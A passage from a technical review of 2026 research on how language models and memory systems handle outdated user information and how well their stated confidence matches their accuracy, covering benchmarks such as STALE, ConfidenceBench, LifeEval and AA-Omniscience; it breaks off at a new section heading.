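Three queries follow each history, which makes 1,200 in all. In the paper's worked example, the user says that they love their daily ten-mile bike ride to the office. Later they complain that a doctor wants their leg cast to stay on for at least six more weeks. The queries are roughly these:

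| What the query tests | Query | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the change | Does the user still cycle to the office? | Probably not at the moment |
| Whether it resists a false premise | Since the user enjoys the daily ride, which scenic route could they take to work tomorrow? | Point out that the user has a leg cast |
| Whether it acts on the change | I have to be at the office tomorrow morning. What's the best way to get there? | Suggest a taxi or a lift |

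Each score in the table is an average over the two halves of the benchmark. The last two rows show memory systems, which save notes from each conversation and retrieve some of them for each query. Both used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers.

| Model or system | Recognises the change | Resists the false premise | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
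| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best ordinary model. Overall, it scored 46% on knock-on changes and 64% on direct ones. It was weakest by far on questions with a false premise, mostly going along with them even though it usually recognised that the old fact no longer held when asked directly.

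Part of that may come from the models deferring to the question, which comes after the change and describes the old habit in the present tense. A model could take this to mean that the user has resumed the habit. That makes no sense for someone with a cast on their leg, but a person who moved away from Seattle could have moved back. Even then, a good assistant would mention the conflict, and most of the models almost never did.

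Unlike HoH, STALE passes a response to the direct question if it acknowledges that the old fact may no longer hold. The automatic grader was too strict on everyday requests. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, it had rejected 7 of the 42 responses they considered correct and accepted none they considered wrong. If it rejected Gemini's correct responses at the same rate, Gemini's true score for acting on the change would be about 75%, close to its score for recognising the change. Qwen3.5 27B would still have a wide gap between the two scores.

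*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) found that models lose track of a changing situation even in histories of roughly 3,000 to 15,000 tokens, so long histories are not the only cause of such failures. Its test scenarios are synthetic, and they target the kind of careless reading that the paper's own memory system is designed to prevent.

The STALE scores come from models released no later than March 2026. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro and three others. The models are given conflicting memories with no way to tell which is right, so the best response is to point out the conflict and ask the user about it. All five models were better at recognising the conflict than at adjusting their confidence or asking for clarification.

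### Retrieving the update without using it

LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems tested on STALE, usually failed even when it had retrieved the later remark. It retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions and false-premise queries and 67.8% of the everyday requests. In those cases, it still failed 56% of the direct questions, 99% of the false-premise queries and 79% of the everyday requests.

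LightMem's failure begins when it saves the new remark. It looks up similar memories, and the outdated one was among the top three in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those outdated memories as needing an update. Both the old and new memories then remained in storage, and the old one usually ranked first when a question mentioned the old fact.

CUPMem, the prototype built by Chao and colleagues, checks for stale memories when new information arrives. It extracts any change in the user's circumstances from the conversation, then looks for older memories that the change might affect. These can concern other areas of life, so a health problem leads it to check the notes on transport. A language model decides whether to keep each memory, replace it, mark it as stale or record that the current situation is unknown. When a question comes in, CUPMem checks the question's assumptions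 against these decisions before answering.

CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from the questions with false premises, which it checks for explicitly. On everyday requests, it scored 37.5%, while Gemini scored 63%. A weak model may still not suggest a taxi even when its memory records that the user can't cycle. The study didn't combine CUPMem with a stronger model.

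CUPMem also depends on a predefined list of areas of life, and it cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), by another team, reports a lower score for CUPMem on STALE, 51.7%, compared with 52.0% for a new system called StateGraph and between 3% and 6% for three widely used memory systems. CUPMem did slightly worse than one of those three, Mem0, on two general tests of long-term memory, LongMemEval and LoCoMo, so its advantage seems to be specific to expired memories.

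### Does a larger model trust old notes less?

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, compared four Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters on 300 short scenarios. Each asks for a choice between three options, such as which meeting room to use. In half the scenarios, a stored note is the only relevant information. In the other half, the prompt also contains the current value from an authoritative source, such as a calendar. The table shows how often each model followed an outdated note:

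| Information in the prompt | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated note only | 92% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain outdated note and the current value | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outdated note that appears newer, and the current value | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

The first row is weak evidence of the excessive trust that Hu and Ramachandran see in it. The model had to pick one of three options, and nothing in the prompt except the note favoured any of them, so following the note was sensible.

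The second row is more encouraging. Given a plain old note and a current calendar entry, all but the smallest model chose the calendar.

The last row shows the most misleading of several versions of the note. The researchers varied four features of the note separately. Giving the outdated note a later date than the calendar entry had the largest effect on the bigger models, raising their reliance on the note by 52 and 56 percentage points, compared with 26 and 15 for the smaller two. A one-day difference was enough to produce this effect. Making the source look official raised reliance by only 11 to 14 points, whatever the model's size.

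Larger models seem to be more vulnerable here because they read dates better. Most tests of outdated information reward a model for preferring the later of two dates, but in this case that date was false. The calendar entry was labeled as current, which was a reason to hesitate, but the record contributed to the failure at least as much as the model did. A memory system could easily produce such records if it stamps each note with the day it last rewrote the note instead of the day the fact was known to be true.

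The researchers also compared two remedies. When the outdated and current values both appeared unlabeled, the models were right only 37% to 49% of the time. Labeling each value with its source and date raised accuracy to 90% and 95% for the two larger models, but only to 79% and 72% for the two smaller ones. Removing the outdated value raised accuracy to between 95% and 100% for all four.

Two checks suggest the findings aren't limited to Qwen3 or to memories. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were also much more likely to follow an outdated note with a later date. When the researchers presented the same wrong information as a document, the three smaller Qwen3 models relied on it more than on a memory. But every model in the study is small by the standards of late 2026, and the trend with size may not continue in larger ones.

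### The harm done by leaving the old version in place

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of statements in each prompt fixed, which ruled out the possibility that removing an outdated value helps only because it leaves less to read. The paper used 74 questions from an existing benchmark of numbered statements, in which a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. One set of prompts contained the latest statement and three unrelated ones. The other set replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete version of the fact.

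Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B answered every question correctly when the latest statement appeared with only unrelated ones. When the obsolete version was present, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. In all 50 cases where an answer changed from right to wrong, the model had picked the obsolete value, even though the prompt explained how the numbering worked.

Age may not be the only reason models favoured the old value. The benchmark's updates are invented and often contradict common knowledge. One replaces Pierre Beaumarchais, the real author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, with Thomas Kyd. A model that picks Beaumarchais may be drawing on what it learnt in training. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names or with the order reversed.

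*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) avoids that problem by using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for. Similarity search returned an outdated statement first for 53% of the test questions, because the old and new statements match a question about equally well. Putting the more recent of the two best matches first brought the current statement to the top 92.5% of the time.

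That seemingly simple solution leaves the outdated statement in the prompt. One of the two models that read the results was less accurate than with the original search. For each question in another comparison, two memory systems returned the same statement first, but one had removed outdated versions and the other had kept everything. When the prompt showed no dates, this difference changed accuracy by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for the other.

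To remove an outdated version, a system has to recognise that two statements describe the same fact. When every statement used full names, matching those names put the current statement first 97.2% of the time. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the figure fell to 16.9%. A program that also had a list of possible short forms reached 77.6%. Real conversations are full of short forms, so the 97.2% result is a poor guide to performance in ordinary use.

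### Keeping expired memories as history

Deleting outdated memories can remove information a user still needs. Someone filling in a visa application, for example, may need the address they left two years ago, which the old note still records correctly. *A-TMA* (2026) accounts for this with 800 questions about past and current situations in ten user profiles.

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that keeps every memory but gives it one of four labels. Suppose an agent has noted that a hotel has rooms on January 10, concluded that the user can stay there, and made a decision on that basis. Then the hotel sells out. PACMI marks the note about rooms as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification, and the decision as historical only. Unaffected memories stay active. PACMI favours active memories and new information for questions about the present, and superseded and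 historical memories for questions about the past.

The researchers tested this on 100 cases with three questions each: one about the present, one that assumes the outdated fact, and one about the past. PACMI answered all the questions about the past correctly, while a rival method that rewrote memories when they changed got only 42% right because it had overwritten the answers.

Overall, PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, and the next best system made 29. Nearly all of this difference came from the questions with an outdated assumption, which fits the results of STALE. When Wang and colleagues removed the step that checks a question's assumptions, PACMI's errors on those 100 questions rose from 3 to 50.

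It is less clear how much PACMI gained from following the consequences of a change from one memory to the next. Without this step it made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The step had little opportunity to help because each case had only six old memories, and the model usually received most of them together with the new information and could work out the consequences itself.

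The effect may differ for longer chains of consequences. In tests of StateGraph, removing a similar step lowered the F1 score for revising the right memories from 79.3 to 38.4 for memories two links from the original change, and from 75.1 to 17.9 for those three or more links away. These scores measure the state of the memory, not the quality of the answers.

The researchers also gave PACMI the links between memories, which a real agent would lack, so it never had to discover that a sold-out hotel affects a travel plan or that a leg cast affects a commute. On STALE, where models have to discover such links themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 69% of the knock-on changes when asked about them directly, and GPT-5.4 recognised 9%.

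## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy (ConfidenceBench and related tests)

Most of the tests so far look at which answer a model gives. FinDendro also records claims of knowledge, but it doesn't ask for a probability, as several studies from 2026 do. The questions in those studies mostly have fixed answers, so they measure how reliable a model's confidence is when its knowledge isn't out of date.

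### Two hundred private questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the most compact of these tests, ConfidenceBench, in July. It has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, kept private so that they can't leak into training data. Fifty are spatial puzzles, and fifty are calculations where one rounding slip gives a plausible wrong answer. Fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a Harry Potter chapter. The last fifty are "unknowable", such as one asking the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026.

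In the prompt, the researchers ask for a letter and a confidence rating in whole numbers from 0 to 100, and explain that 100 means certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. If a model refuses or gives an unreadable reply, they choose an answer at random and record 25% confidence. Fifteen models took the test three times each. One human volunteer took it once, with internet access and one minute per question.

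The main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% is right a quarter of the time, so the expected score is

$$0.25 \times (0.25-1)^2 + 0.75 \times (0.25-0)^2 = 0.1875$$

The researchers use this as their baseline. The table gives the results for the human and ten of the models. The last column is a second baseline, calculated here from each accuracy figure. It is the score a model would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, for example 76% for Claude Opus 4.6.

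| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
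| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. That rests on a tie at 0.103, which Claude Opus 4.6 wins only on the unrounded scores. The middle of the table is more convincing. The human, GPT-5 Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were all right about 70% of the time, but their Brier scores range from 0.105 to 0.213.

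A Brier score also rewards accuracy, which helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expected calibration error comes closer to measuring calibration alone. It sorts answers into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. The human had the smallest error at 0.053, followed by GPT-5 with standard reasoning at 0.067 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.069. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 0.086, larger than the 0.083 of GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model.

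Five models scored worse than the 0.1875 baseline, but a model can do that without being overconfident. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did clearly worse than the constant-confidence baseline, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did somewhat better. Flash-Lite's stated confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or above 80%, and it had little relation to whether the answer was right.

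Two models beat the human, but by only 0.002. Each model's score varied by more than that between runs, and a different set of 200 questions could easily have moved the scores by 0.01. The human result also comes from one person who took the test once. Relative to accuracy, the human's confidence was the most informative, cutting the score by about half, from 0.208 to 0.105.

On the unknowable questions, the better models stated 25% confidence, as they should when guessing, but they were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence. Another explanation is that some of the questions aren't truly unknowable, because a model may have learned what colour kiosks in Madrid usually are. The prompt also gives 25 as the number for a guess, so a model may have used it even when it had weak evidence for an answer. The human got 28% of these questions right,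 which is close to chance.

With 50 questions per category, the margin of error on a model's accuracy in any one category is up to 14 percentage points. Differences as small as that between GPT-5 at standard (0.117) and high (0.121) reasoning effort therefore mean little. The drop from low effort (0.141) to standard is better evidence that longer reasoning helps calibration.

### Confidence on hard and easy questions

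*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026), a larger, preregistered study, tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. The models were overconfident on average, stating 88% confidence but answering 79% of questions correctly, though this average depends heavily on the questions. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance exam, where average accuracy was 58.6%, but all except the smallest model were underconfident on easy science questions and reading passages.

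The 79% figure seems to weight the easier sets more heavily. Accuracy was below 60% on three of the six sets, so even perfect scores on the other three would give an equally weighted average of only 78%. The nine-point gap would have been wider with more hard questions and narrower with more easy ones.

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. It can arise without vanity or wishful thinking, whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. In the extreme case, a forecaster who says 80% for every question will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

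To vary difficulty without changing the kind of question, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval. They give a model a person's sex and the age the person has already reached, and ask it to guess the age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the real probability. If the model guesses age *k* and the allowed error is *r* years, that probability is

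$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where *S* is the chance that the person lives to age *i* and *q* is the chance of then dying at that age. This lets the researchers compare the stated probability with a known one on every question, instead of waiting to see whether a guess was right.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the real chance of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real chance was 92.0%.

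LifeEval also gives the clearest evidence that confidence can be wrong independently of accuracy. Ten of the 11 models guessed about equally well, with an average real chance of success between 53.0% and 54.5%. Their average stated confidence ranged from 49.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.8% for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence barely changed with difficulty. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 53.5% confidence against a real chance of 54.2%. The correlation between their confidence and the real chance was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six models. The hard-easy effect therefore looks more like a weakness of older chat models than a fixed property of language models.

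The result may not carry over to outdated knowledge. In LifeEval, the difficulty is clear from the question, because one year is a narrower target than 20. But a question about an office holder reads the same however long ago the model's training ended.

### The same answer, attributed to the model or the user

When a model rates an answer it has just given, its confidence could depend on the answer's content or on the fact that the model gave it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense separated the two in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026). They took questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, so three of every four answers were wrong. In one version, the answer appeared in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it, and in the other it appeared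 in the user's message. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

The experiment covered six open models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and three ways of measuring confidence. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own:

| How the researchers measured confidence | Average increase, six open models | Increase, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of replying that the answer is true | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
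| A stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The size of the effect varied a lot. For stated percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. It also appeared when the models answered open questions, so it doesn't depend on having a list of options to choose from. Models often defer to users, which would have pushed the difference the other way.

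In the percentage test, the two prompts differed in more than authorship. One asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and the instructions before the question differed too. Some extra confidence in one's own answer is also reasonable. If a model gets 70% of such questions right, an answer it chose has a 70% chance of being correct, while an option picked at random has a 25% chance. Here, though, the researchers had written the answer into the model's turn, so the model was relying on a choice it never made.

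Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answers as the user's when asking how confident it is in them. This improved calibration, but almost anything that lowered confidence would have done so. Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average totals were between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and still between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. Measuring AUROC in both versions would show whether the change also helps a model tell right answers from wrong ones or just makes it less confident in everything.

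The same paper compares each model before and after instruction training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On average, this training raised MMLU accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised expected calibration error by 13.1 points. The conversation format added another 2.7 points of calibration error, so most of the overconfidence evidently came from the training.

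### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Part of the explanation may be how developers score their models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that most benchmarks reward models for bluffing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering, so guessing scores better than declining whenever *p* is above zero. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

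Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than it would give a fair answer containing a made-up fact. They conclude that adding a few tests of hallucination (fluent but false statements) won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then earns on average

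$$p - k(1-p)$$

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *t* equal to *k*/(1 + *k*) and solve for *k*:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and 90% gives 9 points. For 75% the penalty is 3, although the paper misprints it as 2. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% sure scores an average of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points by answering. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so it should decline.

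The penalty can make declining to answer the better choice for a model with outdated knowledge. In the earlier example of 100 questions asked a year after training, the model gets 63 of 70 fixed questions right but only 9 of 30 changeable ones. Under plain accuracy, declining the changeable questions lowers its score from 72 to 63. With a penalty of 3 points per error, declining them raises its score from −12 (72 − 3 × 28) to 42 (63 − 3 × 7).

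Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, one model may decline more often than another only because the penalty for an error was left open to interpretation. Stating the threshold also makes it possible to repeat the test at several thresholds and check whether a model declines more often as the penalty rises. The right penalty in real use depends on the harm an error would do, and Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold in a benchmark will be somewhat arbitrary.

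The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks made today's models overconfident. The closest evidence comes from training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that rewarding a model only for right answers often harms its calibration. They had models state a confidence with each answer and added a Brier score to the reward, which improved calibration. Human ratings may also contribute to overconfidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that if users prefer assured answers, training on their preferences will teach models to sound sure.

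### A benchmark that subtracts points for errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, applies a penalty of this kind. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and a score from −100 to 100. Wrong answers lower the score as much as right answers raise it, so a model with equal numbers of each scores 0. Refusals do not lower the score. Guessing therefore improves a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure, which is a lenient threshold for a medical or legal question.

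When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0, the score a model would get by refusing every question, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). xAI's Grok 4 answered the most questions correctly, but Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or were public, adds new ones and corrects ambiguous ones. On the November 7 leaderboard, reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), Google's then unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4.2%, among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. With at least 45% right and at most 4.2% wrong, its net score must be above 40. The change in questions doesn't easily explain such a large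 rise from barely above 0 within a year, especially since the new version dropped easy questions.

The 45% condition matters because a model can reduce its errors by refusing more, as GPT-6 Astra did on FinCutBench. A net score accounts for this because a refusal earns nothing where a right answer would have earned a point.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model, which Anthropic released two days after that leaderboard update, first on the company's overall index with 65 points. This score is weak evidence of how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, because avoiding false answers on AA-Omniscience counts for 5% of the current version of the index, and accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%. The weighting partly addresses Kalai and colleagues' complaint, since a widely followed ranking now penalises bluffing, but accuracy still counts for twice as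 much.

### One hundred open conjectures

AA-Omniscience tests facts that a model could have memorised, whereas a model asked whether it can solve an open problem has no answer to remember. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues used such problems to test OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. On August 12, they had the model list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved spaces with differential equations. Half were to be little known and half moderately known. They told it to include only conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, and it gave a probability for each. It then worked on all of them until September 1, with web search and several copies running in parallel.

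The researchers excluded 13 problems. Eight had been solved before the forecasts, two by the model while it prepared the list and six in published work. Two others had flawed wording that allowed a trivial solution, and three weren't clear true-or-false questions. The model had listed five of the eight solved problems as open, a small example of outdated knowledge affecting a plan.

On the remaining 87 problems, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, so it should have solved about 54. It solved 9, or 10.3%, all with computer-checked proofs.

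| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model solved nine open research problems in under three weeks, but its forecasts were far too high. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% every time. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof.

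Yet the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Pairing each of the 9 solved problems with each of the 78 unsolved ones gives 702 pairs, and the solved problem had the higher forecast in about 71% of them, counting ties as half. Dividing every forecast by six would lower the average to 10.3%, exactly the share that the model solved, and the Brier score to about 0.09, judging by the band averages. The AUROC would still be 0.714 because the order wouldn't change. A mathematician could therefore use the original forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to estimate how many solutions to expect.

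How well the forecasts rank the problems is less certain than that they are overconfident. With only nine successes, a rough 95% margin for the AUROC runs from about 0.52 to 0.91. The successes also aren't all independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% were solved, compared with five of the other 70.

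About 60% of a well-calibrated model's 60% forecasts would come true however it chose the problems, so the selection method does not explain the poor forecasts. But asking for 100 problems above 50% may have inflated the numbers. A model that could find only 20 such problems would have had to return a short list or round the rest up, and nearly half of the forecasts fall in the lowest band allowed. Giving the model problems chosen by someone else, with no minimum probability, would remove that pressure and show whether its low forecasts are any better.

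### Forecasts of events that had not happened yet

Forecasting tournaments also use questions whose answers can't be memorised, and the best AI systems do much better there. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a regular contest between bots (programs built around language models) and ten professional forecasters. Both assign probabilities to future events, and the scoring rewards high probabilities on what then happens and heavily penalises overconfident forecasts that turn out wrong.

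*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The gap was 8.9 to 20 points in the four rounds from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, and 1.25 points in spring 2026. The summer p-value implies a margin of error of about plus or minus six points. The two teams may not be equal, but a gap as large as those of 2024 and 2025 is now unlikely.

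Individual results still favour people slightly, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Most bots were much weaker than the top ten bots, and a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals. A separate contest supports the main result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

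These scores combine calibration with knowledge and research skill, so a bot could make up for slightly inflated confidence by finding better information. Bot builders can also add searches, instructions and ways of averaging several forecasts to the underlying model. Still, a system as overconfident as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was about its conjectures could hardly have matched professionals under this scoring.

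The difference may come from the kind of question. A bot forecasting a company's sales or an election can start from how often similar things have happened, but ChatGPT had little record of its own attempts at open conjectures. It was also predicting its own success, which the Metaculus bots mostly were not. If this explanation is right, a model might estimate reasonably well how often ministers leave office and still be overconfident that its own answer about a minister is correct.

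## Whether confidence rises when evidence is only repeated or summarised

A model can pass a calibration test and still show trust inflation, because the test compares the model's confidence with its accuracy, not with the strength of the evidence it was given. Suppose a test repeats the museum example many times. In half the cases, the three reports of new opening hours are independent and justify 89% confidence. In the other half, they are copies and justify only 67%. If the model gives 78% every time, it will look calibrated, because the hours will have changed in 78% of all cases. Yet its confidence is 11 points too high for the copies and 11 points too low for the independent reports.

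A direct test keeps the evidence the same and changes only how often or how firmly the prompt presents it, so any rise in confidence must come from the presentation.

### One question in four versions

Suppose the question is whether a drug prevents migraines, and the odds are even before any evidence comes in. A small study finds a benefit, which is twice as likely if the drug works. The same finding from a large, careful study is 20 times as likely if the drug works. The table shows the confidence that each version of the evidence justifies, along with the answers of two models that take shortcuts:

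| What the model reads | Justified confidence | Model that only counts documents | Model that only judges quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small study | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Three articles about that one study | 67% | 89% | 67% |
| Three small studies by separate teams | 89% | 89% | 67% |
| One large study | 95% | 67% | 95% |

Confidence should be the same for the small study and the three articles about it, higher for three separate small studies, and highest for the large study. But if the large study's finding were only 8 times as likely when the drug works as when it doesn't, confidence should be the same as for the three small studies, so the test's designers have to set this ratio in advance.

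A test needs both the copied articles and the separate studies, because the copied articles alone would not detect a model that bases its confidence only on quality, as the weakest-link rule does, and the separate studies alone would not detect one that counts documents.

The prompt must also make clear where the reports come from. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule using only the content of the reports can be right for both copies and independent reports.

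As of early December 2026, no benchmark appears to run all four versions, but several experiments cover parts of the comparison.

### Copies against independent reports

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reports the closest experiment. Each of its 2,976 puzzles has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each give three reports on it. Each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers vary how strongly errors are correlated between reports from the same source, from 0 (independent reports) to 1 (reports that always agree, like copies). The prompt gives all the probabilities, so every puzzle has an exact answer, and the models reply with a probability.

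The table shows how much confidence three agreeing reports from one source justify, starting from even odds, and roughly how confident Claude Haiku 5.5 was after receiving them. The percentages are calculated here from the weights that Shao and colleagues fitted to the answers, and those weights fit Haiku's answers only loosely.

| Correlation between errors | Justified confidence | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
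|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 79% |
| 1 | 65% | 86% |

Haiku gave three copies nearly as much weight as three independent reports should get. Two older open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave three copies the weight of 3.4 and 5.5 independent reports, respectively. GPT-6 Luna instead repeated the starting probability in about half of the puzzles. But Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact answer in all but two puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one.

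The difference may come from how much the models could calculate before answering, since the prompt gave every probability and the task was largely a calculation. Opus and Sol had reasoning switched on, Haiku and Luna did not, and the researchers instructed Qwen and Gemma not to show any reasoning. When they gave Haiku the same instruction, its near-exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. In another run, the researchers described the correlation only in words, so the models no longer had the numbers to calculate the exact answer. Opus and Sol still adjusted for the correlation, but Opus came within 0.001 of the exact answer in only 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in only 435.

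An obvious remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. When the reports were copies, this instruction reduced the average squared distance between Haiku's probability and the right one from 0.031 to 0.001. When the reports were independent, it increased the same error for Opus from almost zero to 0.044, because the model followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. A milder note that warned against both over-counting and under-counting did almost no harm to any of the four commercial models, but it usually helped little.

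### Two papers from one trial

Real documents don't come with a figure for how correlated their evidence is. In medicine, for example, one clinical trial often leads to several papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat such papers as separate evidence. One case used the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The prompt contained the main paper from the STRIVE trial, to which the researchers added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the main paper from a different trial, ARISE.

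When asked which of the two additions was independent, GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all ten attempts for each of three such cases. But when asked in a fresh conversation to assess the combined evidence, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts. It handled exact repeats correctly but gave too much credit to a new paper on old data.

In two other cases, GPT-5.5 made this error in four of five attempts. When instructed to group papers by trial, it no longer made the error in either case and still counted the independent trial. The instruction did not help Qwen3 4B or Gemma 3 4B.

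Five cases are a small sample, and repeated attempts on the same text add little. The outcome also records which label the model chose, not how confident it was. In one of the original cases, the error disappeared when the researchers explained in the prompt how to treat papers from the same study, so GPT-5.5 may have applied a looser definition of "independent corroboration" than they did.

### Number against quality

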